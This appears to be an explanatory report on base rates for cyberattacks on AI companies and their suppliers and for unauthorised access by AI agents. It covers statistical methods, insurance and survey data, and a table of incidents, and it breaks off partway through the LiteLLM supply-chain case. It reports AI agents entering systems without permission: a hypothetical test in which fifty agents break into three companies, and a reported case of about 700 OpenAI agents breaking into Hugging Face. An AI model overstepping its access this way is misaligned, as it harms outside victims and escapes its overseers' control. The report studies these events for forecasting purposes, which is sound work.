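# Base rates for cyberattacks on AI infrastructure and unauthorised access by AI systems, and the difficulty of forecasting from them

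## What is counted, and what a base rate requires

AI infrastructure is the computers, cloud accounts, software libraries, data stores and suppliers that companies use to build and run AI systems. It includes model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Unauthorised access is entry to a system, account or data without the permission of whoever controls it. People gain unauthorised access to AI infrastructure, and AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, have also gained unauthorised access to computers.

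To estimate how likely another such event is, forecasters usually start with a base rate, the number of past events of that kind divided by the number of opportunities for them to happen. They then adjust it for whatever is special about the case. Nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding what to count as an event and what to count as an opportunity, and those decisions can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

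### A base rate for burglary

Suppose an American household wants to know its chance of a burglary next year. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates from a US government survey that there were about 1.1 million household burglaries in 2024, or 8.2 for every 1,000 households. The second figure is a base rate. Its reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar enough to the future case, is every household in the country. Its exposure, the amount of opportunity for the event, is the number of households multiplied by one year.

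Other reference classes give different rates. Tapp and Coen break down property crime as a whole, which adds trespassing, vehicle theft and other theft to burglary, by location. The national rate was 97.6 per 1,000 households, the urban rate 181.6 and the rural rate 48.3. Using the national rate would therefore overstate a rural household's risk twofold and understate an urban household's by almost half. The narrowest class is not always the best choice, because it contains the fewest cases. Every household also belongs to many classes at once (rural, rented, on a busy road), and no statistical rule determines which one to use. The survey covered 69,396 households, enough to divide into some smaller classes. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, so a forecaster who divides them by size, country and security spending is soon left with a single company in a class.

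Exposure must also be defined carefully. Epidemiologists divide new cases of a disease by total person-time. Columbia University's *Incidence Rate* defines this as the sum of the time each person spent at risk. Martin notes in *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time* that 100 people followed for two years give the same denominator as 200 people followed for one. For AI developers the matching unit is the lab-year, one developer observed for one year, so five developers observed for four years make 20 lab-years.

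Treating those two records as equal assumes that lab-years are similar, which is a strong assumption for a company with ten times as many machines and would-be thieves in its fourth year as in its first. Martin also warns that such a rate is not a probability. Unlike a probability, it can exceed 1. For example, three intrusions in two lab-years give a rate of 1.5 per lab-year.

### Three kinds of event

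Headlines about AI and hacking group together three kinds of event. In an attack on AI infrastructure, the victim is an AI company or one of its suppliers. Stealing model weights counts, even if the thief uses no AI. In an intrusion by an AI agent, the agent enters a system without permission and without anyone having told it to break in. This includes cases where a tester sends an agent against a practice target and it enters a stranger's computer instead, because the tester's instruction did not cover that computer. In an AI-assisted attack, people use AI to attack somebody else. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a large attack of this kind, in which a state-sponsored group manipulated the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to target financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies.

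This report concerns the base rates of attacks on AI infrastructure and intrusions by AI agents. It sets aside AI-assisted attacks, except where a record mixes them in, partly because nobody has found a workable denominator for them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tried to establish whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were doing more or less harm per attack, but abstained from a judgement. The number of attempts is unknown because attackers don't disclose them and failed attacks go unreported. No source sorted the breaches by how much AI the attackers had used, and the team assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector involve some. On that assumption, "AI-assisted attack" means almost the same as "serious cyberattack", and the frequency of such attacks is little guide to the risk at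 an AI company or from an AI agent.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, makes a similar distinction, listing unauthorised access to model weights separately from loss of control of a model (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). But both clauses require death or bodily injury. A theft of weights that injured nobody would not be covered, so the number of reports under the weights clause would be a poor numerator for a base rate of theft.

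The categories can also overlap. If an AI agent breaks into an AI company on its own initiative, the incident is both an intrusion by an AI agent and an attack on AI infrastructure, so a forecaster who adds the two totals counts it twice.

### Occurrence, detection and disclosure

An intrusion can have up to three dates: when the intruder gets in, when someone detects it, and when someone discloses it to the public. Suppose an intruder enters a developer's cloud account in March 2024, an engineer finds the traces in January 2025, and the company announces the break-in in June 2026. A count of known intrusions made at the end of 2024 would miss this one. A count by disclosure date would place it in 2026, which could lead a reader to overestimate how many intrusions occurred that year.

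Many events never have all three dates, because nobody notices some intrusions and victims keep quiet about others. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six stages between a harmful event and its entry in a public database. A count of disclosures therefore gives only a lower bound on the number of events, and even that requires every disclosed case to be real and counted once.

The burglary figures illustrate how far reported incidents can fall short of the total. Police heard about roughly 41% of burglaries in 2024, according to Tapp and Coen, so a forecaster using only police reports would have estimated 3.4 per 1,000 households instead of 8.2. The statisticians could measure the gap because interviewers asked households about crimes whether or not anyone had called the police.

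*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that AI incident databases typically date an incident by when it was reported, which can be days or months after it happened. Recent months therefore look quieter than they were, because some reports about them have yet to arrive. Crime statisticians misdate events too, because they assign each crime to the year of the survey. The 2024 survey covers crimes from July 2023 to November 2024. But they publish the exact window, whereas the lag for an AI incident varies from case to case.

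The right count to start a forecast from depends on how the question is worded. If AI companies suffer ten intrusions a year and announce four, the right starting point is four for forecasting how many they will announce next year and ten for forecasting how many they will suffer. A forecaster who knows only about the four can forecast announcements directly, but to forecast all intrusions they must also estimate the reporting rate, which is the share of intrusions that become public.

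### Writing the question down

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that forces these choices into the open: among [subjects] that [opportunity], how many [events] per [time]? The subjects are the people, companies, systems or conversations under observation, and the opportunity is whatever exposes them to the event. For attacks on AI infrastructure, a question in this form could read:

> Among companies that train AI models and keep the weights on computers they own or rent, how many separate intrusions by outsiders into those computers occur per calendar year?

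And for intrusions by AI agents:

> Of the evaluation runs each calendar year that give an AI agent software tools and a network connection, in how many does the agent enter a system without permission from that system's controller?

The subjects and the opportunity together determine the exposure. In the question about companies, the natural unit is the lab-year, which outsiders can count. But it is a blunt measure, because a year counts the same whether the company faced ten attackers or ten thousand. The ideal denominator would be attempted attacks, which are as invisible at AI companies as at banks. Mengesha and colleagues describe this as a general problem with deliberate harms. The population that could be attacked is easy to estimate, but it is less informative than the population that attackers actually target, which is much harder to estimate.

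The question about agents has a better denominator, the number of evaluation runs. A run is one attempt by a model at a test task, recorded in a transcript, so a developer that keeps its transcripts can in principle count its runs exactly. Outsiders depend on the developer to publish the total. The question excludes agents working for customers, whose exposure would have to be measured in a unit such as sessions or hours of use.

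The event must be defined as precisely as the exposure. Verizon, a telecommunications company that publishes a yearly study of data breaches, uses "incident" for any event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. It uses "breach" only when someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. Mengesha and colleagues cite 3,336 incidents and 927 breaches in finance and insurance from Verizon's 2025 report. Using that incident count to forecast breaches would overestimate them by a factor of more than three.

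Mengesha and colleagues take it as a sign that a question is too narrow when many cases match it in part but few match it in full. Their procedure for searching incident databases does not report a trend if either of the two periods being compared has fewer than three full matches. A question restricted to stolen model weights could easily fall below that threshold.

### Three quantities inside one count

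The main complaint of Mengesha and colleagues about raw incident counts is that they run together three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely companies have deployed AI systems, and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. As rough arithmetic:

*recorded incidents ≈ reporting rate × exposure × events per unit of exposure*

For intrusions, the event counted is the unauthorised access itself, whether or not damage follows. Suppose the public record contains four intrusions at AI companies in one year and eight in the next. Companies may now disclose half of their intrusions instead of a quarter, there may be twice as many companies, or intruders may be getting into each company twice as often. Any one of these would explain the doubling, but only the last means that a given company is in more danger.

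The separation works well for self-driving cars, where good data are available. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that driverless mileage rose from about 57 million miles to about 187 million over the same period. The rate therefore fell from roughly 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. The mileage is partly extrapolated from milestones that the operator Waymo announced, so the exact rates are uncertain, but mileage grew so much faster than crashes that the rate probably did fall. Compulsory reporting helps a great deal, because the reporting rate can then cancel out of the comparison.

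Intrusions lack that advantage, and the rate at which they are reported changes for reasons unrelated to danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, says that public attention to AI brings more submissions to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly news reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper's guess is that under-reporting is by far the stronger effect. Databases that rely on the media also over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies disclose to US financial regulators. A count of break-ins by company may therefore partly reflect how closely journalists watch each one.

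Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to levels for this reason. If half of all incidents go unrecorded in each of two years, the ratio between the years is still correct, but a base rate calculated from either year's record is half the true rate.

### One event or fifty

Even with perfect reporting, two careful people can count the same events differently. In a hypothetical case, a developer puts 2,000 agents through a security test in one year, with one agent per run. A faulty network setting leaves the test open to the internet. Fifty agents take part in break-ins at three outside companies, on eight occasions.

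| Unit of counting | Number | Rate it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Cause (the faulty setting) | 1 | 1 per lab-year |
| Victim (a company) | 3 | 3 per lab-year |
| Intrusion (a separate entry) | 8 | 4 per 1,000 evaluation runs |
| Agent | 50 | 25 per 1,000 evaluation runs |

All four rows are correct. An insurer that pays each injured company wants the count of victims. Someone asking whether the developer will have another such episode next year should give more weight to the count of causes, because the fifty agents shared one fault and a single repair would have stopped them all. Treating them as fifty independent observations would make one accident look like a solid statistical sample.

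Crime statisticians have long had to publish several counts side by side. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* reports 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 US households in 2024, but only 7.34% of households, or about 73 per 1,000, suffered any. The difference comes from households that were victims more than once. For police records, the Bureau's *Key Findings from Crime Known to Law Enforcement, 2024* defines an incident as one or more offences committed by the same offender, or by a group acting together, at the same time and place. That definition is hard to apply to the imaginary test above, because it is unclear whether fifty copies of one model are one offender, and the eight entries have no common place.

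Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of one failure are one incident or many. Existing databases reflect this ambiguity. In a case study on chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found twelve matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. Using software, they estimated that those entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, mostly because of two entries that described whole patterns of behaviour.

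The choice of unit also affects how much later investigation changes a count. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the count of attacking agents rose from one or two to roughly 700 after an outside review, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A count of victims would have included Hugging Face once, both before and after the review.

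## What general cyber-incident records show

AI developers are too few and too young to have a long incident record, so forecasters often use a base rate for companies in general. Published annual rates for large companies range from less than 2% to 69%, mostly because the compilers counted different things.

### The longest public record

The largest long-run analysis is the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which covers 2008 to 2024. The institute, a research firm with sponsorship from the US government's cybersecurity agency, started from a commercial database of more than 150,000 incidents. Zywave, which owns the database, compiles it from public material such as breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. Intrusions are the most common type of incident in the study, but it also includes accidental leaks, stolen devices and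 system failures.

About 3,000 incidents entered the public record in each quarter of 2024, up from about 450 per quarter fifteen years earlier. The institute calls this a 650% rise, although the rounded figures give about 570%. Some of the rise reflects increased reporting, and the institute attributes part of the early growth to new breach-disclosure laws. It attributes the acceleration after 2019 to ransomware. The count for the final quarter of 2024 is lower only because late reports had not yet arrived.

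The institute also estimated how likely a single organisation is to have at least one incident in the coming year. It counted each organisation's incidents in rolling 12-month windows and fitted a model in which the frequency can differ by year, sector and size. For a typical organisation, the probability nearly quadrupled, from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024.

The institute calculated that 9.3% by dividing by the number of organisations in its incident database, because nobody knows how many exist worldwide. An organisation enters the database only by having an incident. The institute acknowledges that the result is therefore an upper bound, and argues that organisations prone to future incidents have probably had one already. But it is an upper bound only for incidents that become public, and undisclosed incidents raise the true figure by an unknown amount.

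### Differences by size and sector

The Cyentia Institute reports that risk has risen for smaller firms and fallen for the very largest, but its report gives two versions of the finding. In the summary, the annual probability of an incident more than doubled for firms with revenue under $1 billion and fell by half for those above $100 billion. In the main text, it more than doubled for firms under $100 million and fell by a third for those above $100 billion. Forecasters should rely only on the direction of the changes, which is the same in both versions. The institute has no data on the causes, but guesses that criminals have moved to easier targets and that large security budgets have helped.

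Even after the fall, the largest firms have the highest risk. The table gives two of the institute's comparisons by size. The figures in the middle column are this report's own, calculated by multiplying the 9.3% for a typical organisation by the first multiplier.

| Annual revenue | Probability relative to the median organisation | Implied annual probability | Incidents relative to the number of firms |
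|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.60 | 5.6% | 0.53 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.67 | 6.2% | 2.1 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80 | 7.4% | 7.2 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.20 | 11.2% | 32 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49 | 23.2% | 77 |
| Over $100 billion | 3.46 | 32.2% | 620 |

The largest firms have about six times the risk of the smallest in the first comparison, but nearly 1,200 times as many incidents per firm in the last. Both comparisons use the same incidents, but the first includes only firms already in the database, which leaves out the many small businesses that have never had a public incident. The last uses a commercial directory's count of all firms. It also counts every incident at a firm that has several in a year, whereas the first measures probability and so counts that firm once.

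The institute's latest probabilities by sector are 11.2% for manufacturing, 10.9% for the public sector, 9.1% for healthcare, 8.4% for information (which includes software companies), 7.3% for retail, 6.8% for finance, 4.5% for utilities and 4.1% for entertainment. Differences in reporting account for some of the variation. The institute attributes the public sector's high incident count to stricter disclosure rules than private companies face. The ranking also differs in an appendix, where information firms have 1.55 times the median risk and manufacturers only 1.03 times, perhaps because the appendix pools many years.

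The institute does not publish a combined figure for large information companies. Multiplying its size and sector figures to estimate one would double-count the effect of size if information firms in the database are larger than average.

### Converting a probability into a rate

Probabilities for several companies, or several years, do not add up. Rates do. The usual way to convert one into the other is the Poisson model, in which events happen independently at a steady average rate, written λ. The chance of no event in a year is then e^−λ, so the chance of at least one is p = 1 − e^−λ. Rearranging gives:

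*λ = −ln(1 − p)*

A hypothetical AI developer with revenue between $10 billion and $100 billion would have a probability of p = 0.232 of at least one incident in a year, according to the table. That gives a rate of λ = −ln(0.768) = 0.264 incidents a year, or one every 3.8 years. The rate is slightly higher than the probability because some years contain more than one incident. Five such developers would together have 5 × 0.264 = 1.32 incidents a year, and the chance of at least one incident among them would be 1 − e^−1.32, or 73%. Adding the five probabilities instead would give 116%, which is impossible.

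The 23.2% is uncertain because the appendix with the multipliers does not specify which year's median they apply to. If the right baseline is the institute's mid-2010s estimate of 6.1%, the developer's probability drops to 15% and its rate to 0.16.

For comparison, the Cyentia Institute's older *Information Risk Insight Study 20/20* found that over 60% of the Fortune 1000, the thousand US companies with the highest revenue, had at least one incident in a decade. That denominator includes companies with no incident. The institute compared 56,000 known events with data on the number of firms in the US economy (Claims Journal, 2020). A 60% chance over ten years converts to a rate of −ln(0.4) ÷ 10 = 0.092 a year, or an annual probability of about 9%. The newer study implies 11% for firms with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion. These figures are close enough to suggest that the newer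 study's odd denominator matters much less for large companies, most of which are in the database.

### Surveys, caseloads and insurance claims

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asks companies directly about cyber incidents instead of relying on public records. For its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses in late 2025. In the previous 12 months, 43% had identified a breach or attack, a category that includes receiving a fraudulent email. 19% had been the victim of a cyber crime, usually a phishing email that someone had engaged with or that targeted the business specifically. Excluding phishing, the figure was 3%, and only 1% reported that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to their files or networks. For large businesses, the four figures were 69%, 48%, 6% and 3%. The rate for large businesses therefore varies by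 a factor of 23 depending on the definition.

The narrow figures rest on very few companies. The survey covered 155 large businesses, so 3% of them is about five. The figures also change quickly. The share of large businesses that experienced a non-phishing crime was 15% a year earlier, so a forecaster who carried that figure forward would have overestimated the next one by a factor of two and a half.

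The survey data can also be used to check the Poisson conversion, because DSIT asked how many crimes each victim had suffered. If 19% of businesses are victims, the formula gives 0.21 crimes per business per year. DSIT's estimate of 5.19 million crimes is about 3.7 per business, 17 times as many. The formula fails because the same businesses are hit repeatedly. The median victim had three crimes, the mean was 19, and 5% of victims had a hundred or more. The gap is much smaller for crimes other than phishing, where the formula gives roughly 0.03 per business and DSIT's estimate is roughly 0.05. When some companies are hit more often than others, −ln(1 − p) is a lower bound on the average rate, though it may be close to the actual rate for serious incidents.

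DSIT estimates, with a wide margin of error, that 21,000 UK businesses suffered a hacking crime in one year. The Cyentia Institute finds only about 12,000 incidents a year in public records, even though it counts all types of incident in all countries, so most intrusions evidently never reach a public record.

Incident counts from investigators' caseloads have a different weakness, which is that they lack a denominator. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. They supplied more than 31,000 incidents from the year to October 2025, over 22,000 of them confirmed breaches, but nobody knows how many organisations would have contacted them if something had gone wrong. In an appendix, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against the common mistake of reading the share of breaches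 that involved ransomware, 48%, as an organisation's chance of a ransomware attack. The figure covers only breaches that succeeded, were noticed, and reached a contributor in enough detail to be counted.

Year-to-year changes in a caseload are hard to interpret for the same reason. In finance and insurance, Verizon counted 1,300 breaches, up from 927 in the previous edition. Breaches may have become 40% more common, or contributors may have submitted more cases. Verizon describes its data as "a sample of convenience". Caseloads are good evidence of what breaches consist of, but not of how often they happen.

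Insurers know how many customers they have, but do not always publish the number. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) analysed 10,402 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, of which 98% came from organisations with revenue under $2 billion. Without the number of policies, we cannot tell from that percentage which organisations are at greater risk. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives claims per policy. In the United States in 2025, Chubb received 1.39 claims per 100 policies from companies with revenue under $100 million and 9.95 per 100 from those with $1 billion or more. The rate for the larger companies has varied widely, from 26 per 100 policies in 2020 to 9 in 2022 and 15 in 2024.

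Claim rates also depend on the law. In Europe and the UK, Chubb received only 1.75 claims per 100 policies from large companies in 2025, even though "large" there begins at $500 million. Chubb attributes the gap with the US mainly to lawsuits, which are rare in its European claims. Some American claims arise from website tracking tools that allegedly broke privacy laws, with no intruder involved. Another insurer, Coalition (2026), found that companies with revenue above $100 million claim five times as often as smaller ones. Coalition's overall claim rate was 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026).

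| Record | Event counted | Denominator | All or small organisations | Large organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Any breach or attack | Businesses surveyed | 43% | 69% |
| DSIT | Cyber crime other than phishing | Businesses surveyed | 3% | 6% |
| DSIT | Outsider access to files or networks | Businesses surveyed | 1% | 3% |
| Cyentia Institute | Publicly recorded incident | Organisations in the incident database | 9.3% | 23% ($10 billion to $100 billion) |
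| Chubb, US | Insurance claim | Policies | 1.4 per 100 | 10 per 100 |
| Chubb, Europe and UK | Insurance claim | Policies | 1.6 per 100 | 1.8 per 100 |
| Verizon | Breach known to a contributor | None | No rate | No rate |
| NetDiligence | Insurance claim | None | No rate | No rate |

For a question about intrusions at a large AI developer, the row on outsider access covers the most similar kind of event, but it rests on about five British companies, most of them probably far smaller than the developer. The Cyentia row covers companies closest in size, but it includes leaks and lost devices. A forecaster using only these figures could defend any annual probability from 3% to 23%.

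### Heavy-tailed losses

Risk depends on how much incidents cost as well as how often they happen. Losses from cyber incidents have a heavy tail, which means that rare, very large events account for much of the total. Among incidents from 2015 to 2024 with a known cost, the Cyentia Institute found a median loss of $603,000, a mean of $14 million and a 95th percentile of $32 million. The cheaper half of these incidents accounted for at most about 2% of total losses. For companies with revenue above $10 billion, the median was $2.2 million and the 95th percentile was $266 million.

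If the imaginary developer has an incident every 3.8 years and one in twenty costs more than $266 million, it will suffer a loss that large about once in 76 years. Five such developers would together suffer one about every 15 years. A decade without one would therefore be weak evidence that extreme losses are impossible, or even unusually rare.

Surveys miss almost all of the most costly attacks. Among UK businesses that had a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0 and the 95th percentile was £4,000, according to DSIT. Yet the August 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, as Chubb recounts. A sample of 2,112 businesses will seldom include a victim on that scale, and if it did, that one company would determine the average. DSIT has stopped publishing mean costs of cyber crime for this reason.

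Annual totals, such as the losses that the FBI publishes, are volatile for the same reason, and trends are hard to establish. In 2010, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette argued that the number of personal records lost in a breach follows a power law, with the chance of losing more than V records falling in proportion to V^−0.7. A power law with an exponent below 1 has no finite mean, so the average keeps rising as breaches accumulate, because eventually one is far larger than all the others. The total number of records lost therefore grows faster than the number of breaches, even if attackers and defenders don't change.

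Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest disagreed in the mid-2010s, after analysing a decade of American breach reports. They found that breach sizes followed a lognormal distribution, which is also heavy-tailed but has a finite mean. In their model, neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had increased. They concluded that a heavy tail alone can produce runs of huge breaches that look like a trend.

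Newer data have not settled whether losses are growing. The Cyentia Institute fitted a trend to losses measured in money instead of records. After adjustment for inflation, the median rose fifteenfold between 2008 and 2024, from $190,000 to $2.9 million, and the 90th percentile rose almost fivefold. But the plain median of the 2024 incidents in its database is $950,000, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the model. Typical and extreme losses can also move in opposite directions. For intrusions alone, the median doubled while the 90th percentile fell from $221 million to $7.4 million.

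Missing data add to the doubt. In *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026) cleaned the public breach collection that Edwards and colleagues had used. For 2008 to 2021, they merged 84,631 reports into 38,424 separate breaches, of which 15,732 (41%) had no recorded size. They filled some gaps from government health-breach reports, and kept the larger figure in the more than 7,000 cases where the two sources gave different sizes. That is reasonable for estimating harm to victims, but it could make the tail of the size distribution look heavier.

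News coverage also skews toward costly incidents. The Cyentia Institute found a median loss of $28.5 million among 2024 incidents collected by the news-monitoring company Feedly, 30 times the median in its own database for that year. Estimates of a typical incident's cost based on headlines will therefore be far too high.

### One incident, many victims

The calculation for five developers assumed that an incident at one does not change the chance of an incident at the others. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study: Tsunami Edition* (2021) gives reason to doubt this assumption. It examined the 50 largest incidents that had harmed several organisations at once. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. The damage typically spread because one organisation had trusted access to another's systems or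 held its data.

The *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* covers the 50 largest cases. According to the institute's summary, their median cost was $90 million, and compromises of suppliers produced the largest losses and the most secondary victims. Because the study selected cases by size, it cannot be used to estimate how common such incidents are. Verizon's latest caseload gives a rough indication, with third parties involved in 48% of the breaches it covers, a share 60% higher than the year before, but many of those breaches probably had a single victim.

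Shared suppliers change these probabilities. If the five imaginary developers suffer incidents independently, at least one of them has an incident in 73% of years. If every incident instead comes through a supplier they all use and affects all five, the chance of any incident in a year drops to 23%. The expected number of victims is 1.32 a year in both cases. Shared suppliers should therefore lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance that any developer will suffer an intrusion, and raise the estimate of the chance that several will.

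Real developers fall between these extremes. They rent computers from a small number of cloud companies and build on many of the same software libraries, such as LiteLLM, which attackers have compromised. They also use the same business software as everyone else. Verizon reports that in August 2025 a criminal group used access stolen through one supplier, Salesloft, to reach customer-management accounts at Google, Cisco and the security company Zscaler. A tally of victims would count that campaign at least three times, although it had one cause.

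### Applying these records to AI companies

Of the patterns in general incident records, the common intrusion routes probably apply best to AI developers, whose employees have passwords and email and who run internet-facing software. In the Cyentia Institute's data, intruders used valid accounts, often with stolen credentials, in 43% to 60% of the incidents with a known method. Verizon found a different order, with software vulnerabilities opening the way in 31% of breaches and stolen credentials in 13%. The periods and definitions differ, so the list of routes is more dependable than the ranking. Supplier compromise is the most uncertain entry, coming last in the institute's public records and third in Feedly's news-based data for 2024. The institute suspects that journalists look for such details while companies leave them out of official reports.

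Size effects should carry over too, at least in direction. Large organisations fare worse in the survey, the public record and the claims data. The Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* also finds that exposure to attack rises with revenue in every sector, although it uses a security-rating company's modelled scores rather than observed attacks. Part of the effect may be due to detection, since DSIT notes that small firms may have weaker monitoring and so notice fewer incidents. Revenue is also a poor measure of how attractive an AI company is to attackers. A start-up with few customers may hold model weights that cost a great deal to train, but its revenue would place it among the low-risk firms.

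Governments may want those weights as much as criminals do, and the general record is a poor guide to that threat. Verizon found an espionage motive in 21% of breaches in education and 15% in manufacturing, but only 3% in finance and 2% in healthcare. The share for AI developers could be higher still. If spies caused as many incidents at the imaginary developer as ordinary criminals do, its total rate would double to 0.53 a year, and its annual probability of at least one incident would be 41%. No general dataset can confirm or rule out that scenario. Verizon also says it is less likely to learn of classified breaches, so the espionage shares it reports may be too low.

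Public records are also worst at capturing events like the theft of weights. Most incidents are recorded because a law required a notice, a service failed or somebody sued, and copying a file of weights may cause none of these. The Cyentia Institute acknowledges that its data under-represent incidents with no immediate visible effect and no legal duty to disclose. Much of what the general records count is also unrelated to AI infrastructure. The customer-management accounts in the Salesloft campaign, for example, held no models. A rate borrowed from these records can therefore be too high for attacks on AI infrastructure as a whole and still too low for theft of weights.

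Growth also makes a developer's incident rate harder to estimate, because even a complete record of its past incidents comes from when it was a smaller company. If its revenue rises from $5 billion to $20 billion, it crosses one of the institute's size boundaries, and its implied rate goes from 0.12 to 0.26 incidents a year.

The developers' own record also will not soon show which borrowed rate is right. Five developers would have about four incidents in three years if each had 0.26 a year, and about two at half that rate. Either rate could easily produce either count by chance.

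## Recorded attacks on AI companies and their suppliers

The public record of attacks on AI companies is short, and much of it comes from people outside those companies. *The New York Times* revealed that someone had broken into OpenAI's staff forum. Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model then open only to selected organisations. The security companies Wiz, Oligo and Aikido each found and published a case, and American prosecutors disclosed another in an indictment.

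The table covers fifteen of the better-documented cases, sorted by what the victim lost. Credentials (passwords and digital keys) have their own group because thieves mostly want them for getting into other systems.

| Asset | Victim | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | NovelAI, a small AI developer | October 2022 | October 2022 | October 2022, by NovelAI | Source code and image models |
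| Weights | Meta (LLaMA) | March 2023 | March 2023 | March 2023, by the leaker | Weights that Meta had shared with approved researchers |
| Weights | Mistral, a French developer | January 2024 | January 2024 | January 2024, by the leaker, then Mistral | Compressed copy of an older model |
| Code and plans | Google | May 2022 to May 2023 | Around the end of 2023 | March 2024, by prosecutors | Files on AI chips and data centres |
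| Code and plans | OpenAI (staff forum) | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024, by *The New York Times* | Details of staff discussions about AI technology |
| User data | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer | Unknown | January 2025 | January 2025, by Wiz | Chat histories and keys left exposed, with no known theft |
| User data | OpenAI, through its analytics supplier Mixpanel | November 2025 | November 2025 | November 2025, by OpenAI and Mixpanel | Names, email addresses and similar details of API users |
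| User data | Mercor, a supplier of training data | 24 to 30 March 2026 | Late March 2026 | 31 March 2026, by Mercor | Contractors' personal data |
| Credentials | Hugging Face (Spaces, its app-hosting service) | Unknown | May 2024 | 31 May 2024, by Hugging Face | Some users' stored keys (suspected) |
| Credentials | LiteLLM, a software supplier | 24 March 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 24 March 2026, by users and LiteLLM | Credentials on machines that installed it |
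| Credentials | Mistral's software library | May 2026 | 11 May 2026 | May 2026, by Aikido | Unknown |
| Credentials | LiteLLM | 10 to 21 October 2026 | 21 October 2026 | 21 October 2026, by LiteLLM | Credentials on machines that installed it |
| Computing power | Companies running Ray, a program that spreads AI jobs over many computers | From September 2023 | By March 2024 | March 2024, by Oligo | Computing time and some credentials |
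| Model access | Microsoft (its service for renting OpenAI's models) | From July 2024 | July 2024 | January 2025, by Microsoft | Use of models through customers' stolen keys |
| Model access | Anthropic (Claude Mythos) | April 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026, by Bloomberg | Use of a restricted model |

The table leaves out the break-in that Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 because the intruders were OpenAI's own AI agents (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026).

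### Why the list does not give a rate

A single confirmed case is enough to prove that a kind of event can happen. One leak, for example, showed that model weights shared with researchers can appear on the open internet a week later. Estimating a rate requires a consistent definition, a denominator and some idea of what is missing, and a list of known cases provides none of these.

Five large American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) account for about 20 lab-years from 2023 to 2026. If only outsiders who entered a developer's own systems count, the table has one case, the OpenAI forum, and the rate is 0.05 per lab-year. Adding the Google files, the LLaMA leak, Mixpanel and Mythos makes five cases and a rate of 0.25. Some of those four may not belong in the count, because the Google employee already had access to the files and LLaMA probably leaked through someone Meta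 had given a copy. The higher rate is close to the 0.26 implied by the Cyentia Institute's data for very large companies, but the match means little because the two figures measure different things.

The rate also depends on when the forecaster looks. By the end of 2023 at least five of the cases in the table had begun, but the public knew of only two, NovelAI and LLaMA. The forum intrusion became public more than a year after it happened, and the stricter count above would be zero if nobody had talked to a reporter. OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because its executives reasoned that the intruder had taken no customer data and was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

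Outsiders who find a security flaw can help only if the company responds to their reports. Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 of them (36%) had no channel for reporting security flaws. A vendor without a channel may have no recorded security problems partly because people who found flaws didn't know where to report them.

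### LiteLLM and Mercor

The best-documented case of 2026 began at Aqua Security, a supplier to one of the AI industry's own suppliers. Aqua makes Trivy, a security scanner that the developers of LiteLLM used to check their code before each release. LiteLLM is a free software library that connects applications to AI models from many providers. A criminal group called TeamPCP had got into Aqua's systems, and kept its access because Aqua replaced only some of the stolen credentials. On 19 March the group published tampered versions of Trivy, according to The Hacker News (2026).

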